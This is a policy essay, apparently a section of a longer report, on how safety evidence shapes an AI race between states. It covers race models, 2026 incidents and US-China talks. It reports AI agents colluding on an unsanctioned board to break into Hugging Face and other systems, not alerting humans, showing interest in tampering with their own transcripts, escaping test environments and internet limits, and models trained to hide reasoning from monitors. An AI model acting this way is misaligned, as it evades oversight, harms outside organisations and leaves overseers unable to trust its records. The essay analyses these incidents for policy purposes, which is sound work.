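Suppose the states rank the outcomes this way because both believe control is unsolved. Each state then does best by holding back if it expects the other to hold back, and by racing if it expects the other to race.

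If neither state believes control is unsolved, each may rank racing alone above mutual restraint, reversing its top two outcomes. They then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with their second-worst outcome. The ranking need not change, however, since war and the concentration of power remain dangers even with perfect control, as Katzke and Futerman would point out.

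If A believes control is unsolved but B does not, B races because it expects to win safely. A would have preferred restraint, but it races in response if it thinks its own developers are a little less dangerous than B's. If A thinks that *any* superintelligence would escape control, however, it gains nothing by racing and is better off holding back, though it may be tempted to sabotage B.

Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs show how much a state must trust its rival for holding back to be the better choice. On the reading that fits their argument, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If r is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10r and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r), so holding back is better when r is above 1/9, or about 11%. If a state becomes more confident that it can control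 AI, and its payoff from racing alone rises from 2 to 9, r must be above 50%. If that payoff reaches 10, holding back is not better even if the state is certain that its rival will hold back.

If a state proves that it can control advanced AI, its rival may trust it less to hold back. The rival may reason that racing alone has become more attractive to that state. Racing alone may also become more attractive to the rival if it can use the same methods. Evidence that the state's leaders think control is unsolved has the opposite effect, provided they are also holding back.

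In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, proof of competence makes no difference. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance just as bad as a Chinese accident, so it builds, because 10% is less than 20%. Proof that Chinese engineers would keep control wouldn't change the 20%, but the United States would hold back if it had proof that China had only a 5% chance of building the system.

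### What the race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care competing teams would take. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so taking precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e measures the enmity between teams.

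Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But it wins one time in n, and when it does, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n), and if that figure is above 1, teams take full precautions. With μ at 1, two bitter enemies (e = 1) therefore take half the possible precautions, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams the risk is 80%, and with two teams and half the enmity it is zero.

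The race is riskier when teams know about capabilities than when they don't. If two bitter enemies each learn their own capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, and it stays at 67% if they also learn each other's. When teams are less hostile, openness can be safer than private knowledge, though still worse than ignorance. With e and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 50% if no team knows any capabilities, 78% if each knows only its own, and 67% if all capabilities are known to everyone. A file meant to prove that developers are careful may therefore intensify a race if it also shows how capable their systems are. The sender can leave out some details, but tests for dangerous abilities inevitably provide evidence of both care and capability.

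In the model, full precautions remove all risk, which conflicts with the unsolved-problem view. If full precautions worked only one time in five, the two bitter enemies would still take half the precautions, because the gain from winning and the loss from carelessness would shrink by the same proportion. The risk would then be 90%, compared with 80% if both took every precaution. The teams in the model also cannot stay out of the race.

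A later model gives states that option. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, imagine two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to make, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning the race but carries a greater risk of an accident that would hurt both states. A state that reaches the third and highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology with no risk. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

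Safer technology can increase the overall danger by making states more willing to use it. Stafford and colleagues give an example in which two states are not very hostile and one is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both states wait, and they deploy a weaker version only if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version immediately. With the values in the example, the overall risk of disaster works out at about 4% if the risk per use is 21%, but about 17% if engineers reduce the risk per use to 16%. Even if they reduced it to 5%, the overall risk would be slightly higher than at 21%, when both states wait.

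This happens when the states are holding back because of the danger, and an improvement is big enough to tempt them to deploy but too small to make deployment safe. It is less likely between bitter enemies, because they may already be using the most powerful version, in which case any improvement lowers the risk.

A rival's response also depends on its position in the race. A hostile state that is behind, but has a fair chance of winning if it cuts corners, may take more risks than it would if the race were level. One that is much further behind may give up. If a state's safety evidence reveals that it has a moderate lead, sharing that evidence could therefore lead a hostile rival to take more risks.

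Stafford and colleagues also tried a version with no perfectly safe level of knowledge, which is closer to the unsolved-problem view, and found largely similar results. Neither model uses data from real races, so neither can be used to estimate how likely these outcomes are. The models show what states have an incentive to do, assuming they know the true risks.

### False reassurance

A government misled by a rival's safety evidence may increase its risk while believing it has reduced it. Suppose that building a very capable system carries a 60% risk of catastrophe and that a cautious government has a 20% chance of building one, so the overall risk is 12%. The government then reads a rival's impressive safety file, concludes that good procedure cuts the risk from building to 15%, and becomes 60% likely to build. It thinks the overall risk has fallen to 9%, but if the procedures do nothing,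 the risk has tripled to 36%.

Copying a safety procedure can fail even when the original is useful. A foreign developer might copy OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning but also penalise suspicious thoughts, which can train models to hide them. The monitors would then report fewer problems, and an official visiting both companies might see the same software and the same reassuring dashboard. A state that copies a procedure should therefore test it on its own systems before relying on it.

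A reassured government may also drop precautions unrelated to building AI. Mazarr recommends protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening cybersecurity and preparing to run reduced services during a disruption. These measures would limit the damage from a rival's accident, but they are expensive, and a finance ministry could cite the rival's excellent safety record as a reason to cut them. An official who reports a lower risk should say which precautions still make sense at the new estimate. Many will, because they also protect against criminals and the country's own developers.

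False reassurance can also harm the state that shares the evidence. If the evidence persuades a rival to build a system and the rival loses control of it, the harm may spread to the sender. A sender that wants to look competent has an incentive to leave out failed tests and doubtful results, but these are the evidence most likely to stop a rival from overestimating the sender's safety method.

### Publishing alignment methods

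*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that states publish their alignment methods while keeping secret what makes their systems powerful. They would release training procedures, code, tests and the results of attempts to make models misbehave. The essay claims that a state gives up no strategic advantage by doing this, because alignment methods only help a state avoid losing control. Publishing them would also make rivals' systems safer.

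The essay acknowledges that knowledge of how to align a model overlaps with knowledge of how to make it more capable. Training on human feedback, for example, does both. The essay suggests removing details that would make a rival's systems more capable, and accepting that the rival will gain slightly where this is impossible. Publication therefore does some harm, and probably more than the essay acknowledges, because an army has little use for a powerful system it cannot direct. A method for directing such a system could turn a rival's dangerous experiment into a usable weapon.

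Publishing safety methods should mainly reassure states that fear accidents. Their engineers can try the methods, which is much better evidence than a description. Publication does little to reassure a state that fears domination, and might alarm it by showing that the publishing state's systems will obey orders. Some material is also less useful or more dangerous once it is public, because developers can train models to pass a published test, and a published list of successful attacks can help criminals repeat them. A state could share such tests and attacks privately with a rival's testing institute, but it would have to trust that institute to protect them.

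Whether to publish a method that only partly works depends on whether the rival would build the system without it. Even a modest improvement in safety may prevent a disaster if the rival will build the system anyway, but it may also persuade a rival to build if fear of losing control was holding it back. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to publish until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version of the system safer so that states choose it instead.

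A rival state could also ask for something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. When the rewards for coming first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is the right size. A leader that publishes everything has less to offer in such a pact. But, as with the nuclear locks, it may still gain from giving away a method that clearly prevents accidents.

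### Pairing proof of competence with limits on use

A sender should offer limits on how it will use its AI systems alongside proof that it can control them, or preferably before. The most valuable limits concern what the receiving state fears most. Stafford and colleagues describe how a country might be tempted to launch first in a crisis if AI could find its nuclear weapons or the systems that command them. A sender could therefore promise not to use its most capable systems to look for either.

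A promise alone will not be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja say that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, and Mazarr agrees that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem. He still thinks that formal pledges not to attack each other's AI projects would give the two countries a starting point, and that a state should show restraint in how it uses each new ability. A pledge against sabotage is especially important if the file reveals where the data centres are. As with other promises about intention, the sender should lose something if it breaks the pledge.

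Inspectors must be able to check the limits without learning military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten the inspected state's security. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the chips that train the most capable systems away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors can visit the training chips without seeing the military ones. Someone could still copy a finished model to a military site, so the sender would also have to account for where its models go.

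Proof of competence reassures a rival only if the rival expects less harm from the sender's success than from an accident, so the sender can use this comparison to judge whether its limits are strong enough. In the earlier example of the state that mainly feared domination, proof of competence raised the state's total expected harm from 60 to 70. If believable limits cut the harm it expected from the sender's success from 80 to 20, the total would fall to 24 without the proof and 22 with it.

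## What the events of 2026 show

Until the summer of 2026, predictions of how a rival would react to safety evidence relied on argument, models and invented numbers. Then OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies with elaborate safety programmes, admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies published accounts of the incidents and stopped some of their work, and OpenAI held back a new model. Chinese officials could follow all of this while negotiating with the United States about what to do when AI systems escape control.

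### The break-ins

OpenAI had been testing how well about 1,200 agents could exploit a large collection of real software weaknesses. From 11 to 13 July, some of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, describes the agents as highly persistent and some of their tasks as impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they did so mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

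ChinaTalk reports that none of the agents alerted a human, which may include the roughly 500 that stayed out of the attack. If these had been 1,200 independent trials, the 3/*n* rule would put the chance of an agent reporting such an attack below 0.25%. But the agents were in contact with one another, so there were far fewer independent trials. The result is still poor for anyone who hopes AI systems will report each other's misconduct. METR also found that at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own work, which an investigator would need.

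Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

In an earlier incident, in June, that became widely known later, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data met a security block but still got into a government health-data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI publicly apologised on 28 September, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) by the Chinese state television outlet 央视新闻. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* adds that OpenAI's agents also intruded on several US government sites.

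Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a third used only inside the company. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

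In a smaller case in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got past the limits of a test environment belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute. A Reuters report in The Standard (2026) attributes the finding to unnamed researchers and says Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a Korea Times column by Bloomberg's Catherine Thorbecke, credits it to the American firm Frontier Security. Neither account mentions harm to anyone outside the test.

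These cases do not show that American developers are more careless than Chinese ones. The American companies disclosed most of what the world knows about their failures, whereas outsiders reported the Chinese failure. Suppose two countries each have ten such incidents a year. If developers in one country disclose nine and developers in the other disclose one, the more open country will look nine times as dangerous.

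### What the companies did next

On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report and METR published its investigation with Redwood Research, both with Chinese translations. Translating a report takes almost no effort, so the translations show only that the publishers wanted Chinese readers. Publishing a detailed admission is riskier, because regulators and courts can use it. But OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet once Hugging Face had gone public. Anthropic's disclosure may be better evidence of honesty, provided the three organisations were not about to reveal the breaches themselves.

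Both companies also stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describe a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepared OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

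These measures did not prevent another failure at OpenAI. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead linked the pause to the summer's incidents. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

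A few days later the press reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT‑6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a model it had already built was a bigger sacrifice than a short pause, but OpenAI stayed in the race and has since reported on a successor, GPT‑6.2 Astra.

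### Ordinary mistakes or a warning

Someone who holds the unsolved-problem view can point out that these companies had monitors, test environments, written policies and large safety teams, and that their agents still broke into other people's systems. Those agents were also much weaker than a superintelligence. If developers cannot keep today's agents inside a test, they have little prospect of containing a system that can outthink them.

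On the practice-matters view, the companies made mistakes common to every young industry. Anthropic had misconfigured its tests, which can be fixed. OpenAI had given persistent agents impossible tasks and an environment with gaps. Both companies investigated, told the public and changed what they did, and nobody died. Aircraft became safe through many similar investigations.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took something like the second view. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that he told CNBC on 21 September that the Hugging Face incident was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents", and that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked. An official in Beijing might find this only partly reassuring, because Bessent treated the failure as one that better managers could have avoided but left it to the managers to prevent another.

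A breach followed by a good response could leave the undecided official from the earlier example with the same estimate of risk as before. Suppose careful developers have a 30% chance of such a breach in a year and careless ones 60%. The breach would lower the probability that the developers are careful from 50% to 33%, and raise the estimated risk of catastrophe from 52.6% to 56.1%. If careful developers are also twice as likely as careless ones to respond by publishing an investigation and shelving a model, that response would return the probability to 50% and the estimate to 52.6%.

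The breach may matter more for what it suggests about the difficulty of alignment. If it counts as a bad alignment result, the two sets of numbers used earlier for good results give opposite answers:

- *Hard problems show early.* The chance of a bad result is 10% at the easy level, 40% at the middle level and 80% at the hard level. The breach raises the estimate from 52.6% to 71.3%.
- *Hard problems stay hidden.* The chance is 10% at the easy level, 40% at the middle level and 10% at the hard level. The breach lowers the estimate to 44.4%.

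In the second case the breach is good news, because early trouble suggests that alignment is at the middle level, where care can help. Two officials could therefore agree on all the facts of the breach and still revise their estimates in opposite directions.

Four kinds of further evidence would help to decide between the readings. The best would compare how often agents try to exceed their limits with how often they succeed. A developer could measure both by putting each new model in a sealed copy of the July environment, where a break-in would harm nobody. If attempts become rare, the developers have changed how the system behaves. If attempts are as common as before but fewer succeed, only the containment has improved, and safety depends on it continuing to hold as the systems improve. The developer would have to disguise the environment, since models may recognise such a famous incident.

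OpenAI shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra because, two months after the July attack, its newest model still could not be relied on to stay within its authority, so better test environments had not solved the underlying problem. But OpenAI found this out before release and acted on it, as a careful developer would. The episode supports the pessimists' view that alignment is hard, but also the optimists' view that developers will notice such problems.

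Developers may also be discovering and reporting failures sooner. In July OpenAI learned of its agents' role after the victim had gone public, and Anthropic disclosed its problems more than three months after some of its tests had begun to go wrong. In September OpenAI stopped the affected run itself and reported the matter within five days. But September is only one case, and that failure may have been easier to spot.

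Officials should also look at the rate of failures rather than the number. A company that searches its old records for break-ins will report more of them, even if fewer are happening. Ten incidents in a million hours of agents' work would be an improvement on five in a hundred thousand. Outsiders cannot calculate such a rate from any of the company disclosures described above.

The fourth kind of evidence is outside confirmation that the repairs work. The evaluators who have since entered both companies could provide it if the companies let them examine the repairs.

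### How China read the failures

*Science and Technology Daily*, which China's Ministry of Science and Technology publishes, covered the Hugging Face attack on 29 August. ChinaTalk notes that the article drew heavily on both investigations, published three days earlier, and that its tone was strong but neutral and technical. The newspaper emphasised that no human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It asked how developers could detect such behaviour in time and stop agents from multiplying the danger by working together, but it did not propose any policies.

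Chinese specialists mostly drew practical lessons. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, advised organisations to treat every agent as a potential insider threat. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, was struck by the agents' persistence, since they can fail ten thousand times and still succeed on the next attempt. He also wanted disclosures to separate confirmed facts from speculation and unsupported claims, which an official assessing a rival would want too.

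Other Chinese coverage was less sober. On the social network Weibo, state-led channels promoted hashtags such as "OpenAI lost control of its model" and "Hugging Face sought help from a Chinese model". The second refers to GLM‑5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which Hugging Face used to analyse the attack after the safeguards on American models hindered its analysis. China's state news agency, Xinhua, claimed the model had "saved the day". A Hugging Face employee said the model had helped to contain the attack quickly. But the American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read both investigations and found no evidence that open models had contributed much to the defence while the attack was under way. ChinaTalk adds that the patriotic version may reflect commercial incentives in Chinese media rather than orders from Beijing.

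Two senior Chinese officials spoke about American AI within the next few weeks, and they had different worries. On 1 September Wang Lihong, of the regulator the Cyberspace Administration of China, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems. That is a fear of accidents, and it closely matches what happened in the July attack. On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published a warning about AI in the hands of "hostile forces", and about models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT‑5.5‑Cyber that could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Proof that OpenAI controls its agents well might calm Wang, but it would not reassure Chen, who fears what Americans could do with agents that obey them.

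The day before Chen's warning appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that developers should slow down, and predicted that otherwise a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation, which he thought had to include China. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger", and that the United States should keep its restrictions on selling China the most advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

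Beijing responded mainly to the second half. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while denying it the computing power to work at the frontier.

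Amodei's essay is a real example of an admission that a rival took as an attempt to slow it down. Amodei may well have been sincere about the danger, but he put his warning in the same text as a plan to keep China behind, so a Chinese reader who doubted the warning could easily find a motive for it. An American official who wants such warnings to reassure rivals should keep them separate from arguments for export controls, even if the same people believe both.

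Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the type of risk that Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too. Thorbecke, who quotes him, notes that he also acknowledged the need for balance. Someone who thinks this way takes a rival's accidents as a sign of how far ahead the rival is, so disclosing accidents may not make rivals more cautious.

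### China's rules on loss of control

China's concern about loss of control predates the Hugging Face attack. In September 2024 a safety framework drawn up under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration said it could not be ruled out that future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The September 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and two other agencies told developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents. The Standard, which traces this history, reports that China has also begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents.

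*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* followed in September 2026. Thorbecke reports that it describes AI as having already shown a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. China also published it in English, which she takes as a sign that it was meant for Western readers. The English version is therefore a Chinese counterpart to the translations that OpenAI and METR published. However, a framework is only a policy, and developers in a country with an excellent one can still be careless.

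Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ over which come first. Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as a powerful technology that standards and state supervision can contain. Beijing has not called for a halt to the most capable systems, and since early 2026 it has pressed every industry to adopt AI. But it has sometimes made companies wait, as in 2023, when Chinese developers delayed their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules. This is modest outcome evidence that the Chinese state can hold back a release, though it does not show that the state would stop a training run.

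### How Washington regards Chinese developers

American officials often talk about China's AI but rarely discuss how likely Chinese engineers are to lose control of it. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models by distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and the practice common. Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. President Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

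These are fears about theft, hostile use and falling behind. Better safety practice at DeepSeek or Moonshot would not ease any of them. It might even worsen the fear of falling behind because, as discussed earlier, a rival's success can be as frightening as its failure. The Kimi K3 case would give Washington an obvious reason to ask about Chinese containment, and Thorbecke thinks more such cases are inevitable because Chinese companies have invested so much in agents. She also describes how little each side can see of the risks in what the other is building.

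Some evidence suggests that even good information would not calm Washington. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues this in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. People in Washington told her that the United States could afford to slow down if it were further ahead of China, but nobody could tell her how far ahead would be enough. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. In her view this has changed little, because people who hear it turn to other supposed Chinese advantages:

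- *Talent.* They cite prominent researchers who have gone home to China. Yet of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- *Electricity.* China generates about twice as much as the United States, but its developers lack the advanced chips that would turn the power into computation.
- *Data.* Chinese surveillance is supposed to provide plenty. Both countries' developers in fact train mostly on the same public internet, where only about 1.1% of the content is in Chinese.

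Qian concludes that the problem is more psychological than technical. An official could reply that it is reasonable to look at other measures because benchmarks may miss something important. Her evidence also concerns capability rather than safety. But a safety file could easily fail to reassure in the same way, because recipients who have not decided what would satisfy them can always find another reason to worry. An official who asks a rival for evidence should therefore write down beforehand which answers would lower the estimate, and by roughly how much.

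### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI after their leaders met in San Francisco in 2023. Their officials held the first talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, discussing the technology's risks and global governance. That November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The next event in CCTV News's (央视新闻) account is Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua confirmed afterwards, in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI.

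Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng on 20 September, and they agreed to set up the dialogue formally, with an "incident line" for reporting AI accidents. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on what the leading dangers were, and gave uncontrollable agents as an example. Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed the plan when they met in Washington a few days later. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called September's talks the countries' first AI dialogue, but they had already held one in Geneva.

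It is unclear whether the incident line works. The former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd told Chinese television in early October that he understood it was already running, but Veja reported on 19 November that its details were still to be settled. Both could be true if the governments opened a provisional line first. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis. Such a line also carries news only after something has gone wrong.

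The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected in November would have been the closest any government had yet come to handing another a safety file. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese account, as reported in Taiwan's 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, says Xi called for more coordination to prevent AI safety risks. It mentions an action plan for the overall relationship but no exchange of testing methods. Most of the officials the newspaper lists as attending deal with trade, finance or foreign affairs, and none specialises in testing AI.

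Trump's public position shifted within two days. In Shenzhen he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). In Washington on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", because the technology might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included the understanding on military AI that Bessent described, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check it.

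Nothing more definite had followed by 25 November. That day Beijing responded to reports of new American tariffs, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026). The two presidents plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January.

### Whether anyone's estimate changed

Very little in 2026 indicates that safety evidence changed a rival's estimate. If it had, officials should have said or done something after seeing the evidence that they would not have said or done before, and the evidence should explain that change better than other causes do.

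The best candidate is Wang Lihong's warning, which came six days after the investigations and matches their findings. *Science and Technology Daily* had used both reports by then, so the evidence had clearly reached Beijing. But if the evidence changed Wang's estimate of the risk, it made that estimate higher. It showed Beijing that agents had broken out, and in their reported remarks Wang, Chen and Guo give the American companies no credit for investigating, pausing or publishing. Even the increase is uncertain, since China's regulators had been writing about loss of control for two years.

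The diplomacy is no better as evidence of reassurance. Xi and Trump had agreed on an AI dialogue in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack probably helped put uncontrollable agents and an incident line on the agenda, because Bessent brought up both when he discussed the attack. Yet two governments can cooperate because both have become more frightened. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton made this point on Chinese television when he compared AI to nuclear war. Washington and Moscow worked together to prevent nuclear war in the Cold War because neither wanted it, and they did not need to think well of each other's safety practice to do so.

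Trade bargaining explains much of the friendliness. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China badly needs to stop American export controls from escalating and that Trump is Xi's best option for doing so. After the May summit, CFR's *Beyond Taiwan* had already suggested that cooperation on AI safety might follow the sale of aircraft and soybeans. Speaking kindly about AI is an easy way to protect a valuable relationship. The weeks after the truce expires could test this explanation. If tariffs return and the incident line survives, the two governments probably want it for its own sake.

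Propaganda and diplomatic ambition account for part of the Chinese reaction. The hashtags flattered Chinese models. Beijing also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as Guo said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). It presents its open models to other countries as the safer and fairer choice. When the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November, China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive circles, according to Sina's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). A state with these aims has reason to publicise American failures whatever it privately thinks of them. But propaganda cannot explain all of the reaction, because the government's rules for agents also burden Chinese companies, and it would have had less reason to write them if it cared only about appearances.

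Domestic politics may explain Trump's announcement of guardrails better than anything China did. KJZZ connects the announcement with a wave of technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Voters from both parties had also just shown that they opposed the unchecked growth of data centres. Meanwhile, Washington's policy towards Chinese AI became stricter. TechRadar reports new restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad, and Trump said he would be content to sell China no chips at all. Nothing American officials did that autumn suggests that Framework 3.0 reassured them, if that was its purpose.

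Nothing that happened in 2026 tested the case that matters most to the official, in which one government gives another thorough, good evidence and the other has time to check it. Most of what crossed the Pacific was bad news, general policy or praise for cooperation. The incident line could provide a better test. If one government used it to warn the other of an accident that nobody else had discovered, it would be giving its rival something to exploit, so the rival would have a reason to believe what it said next.
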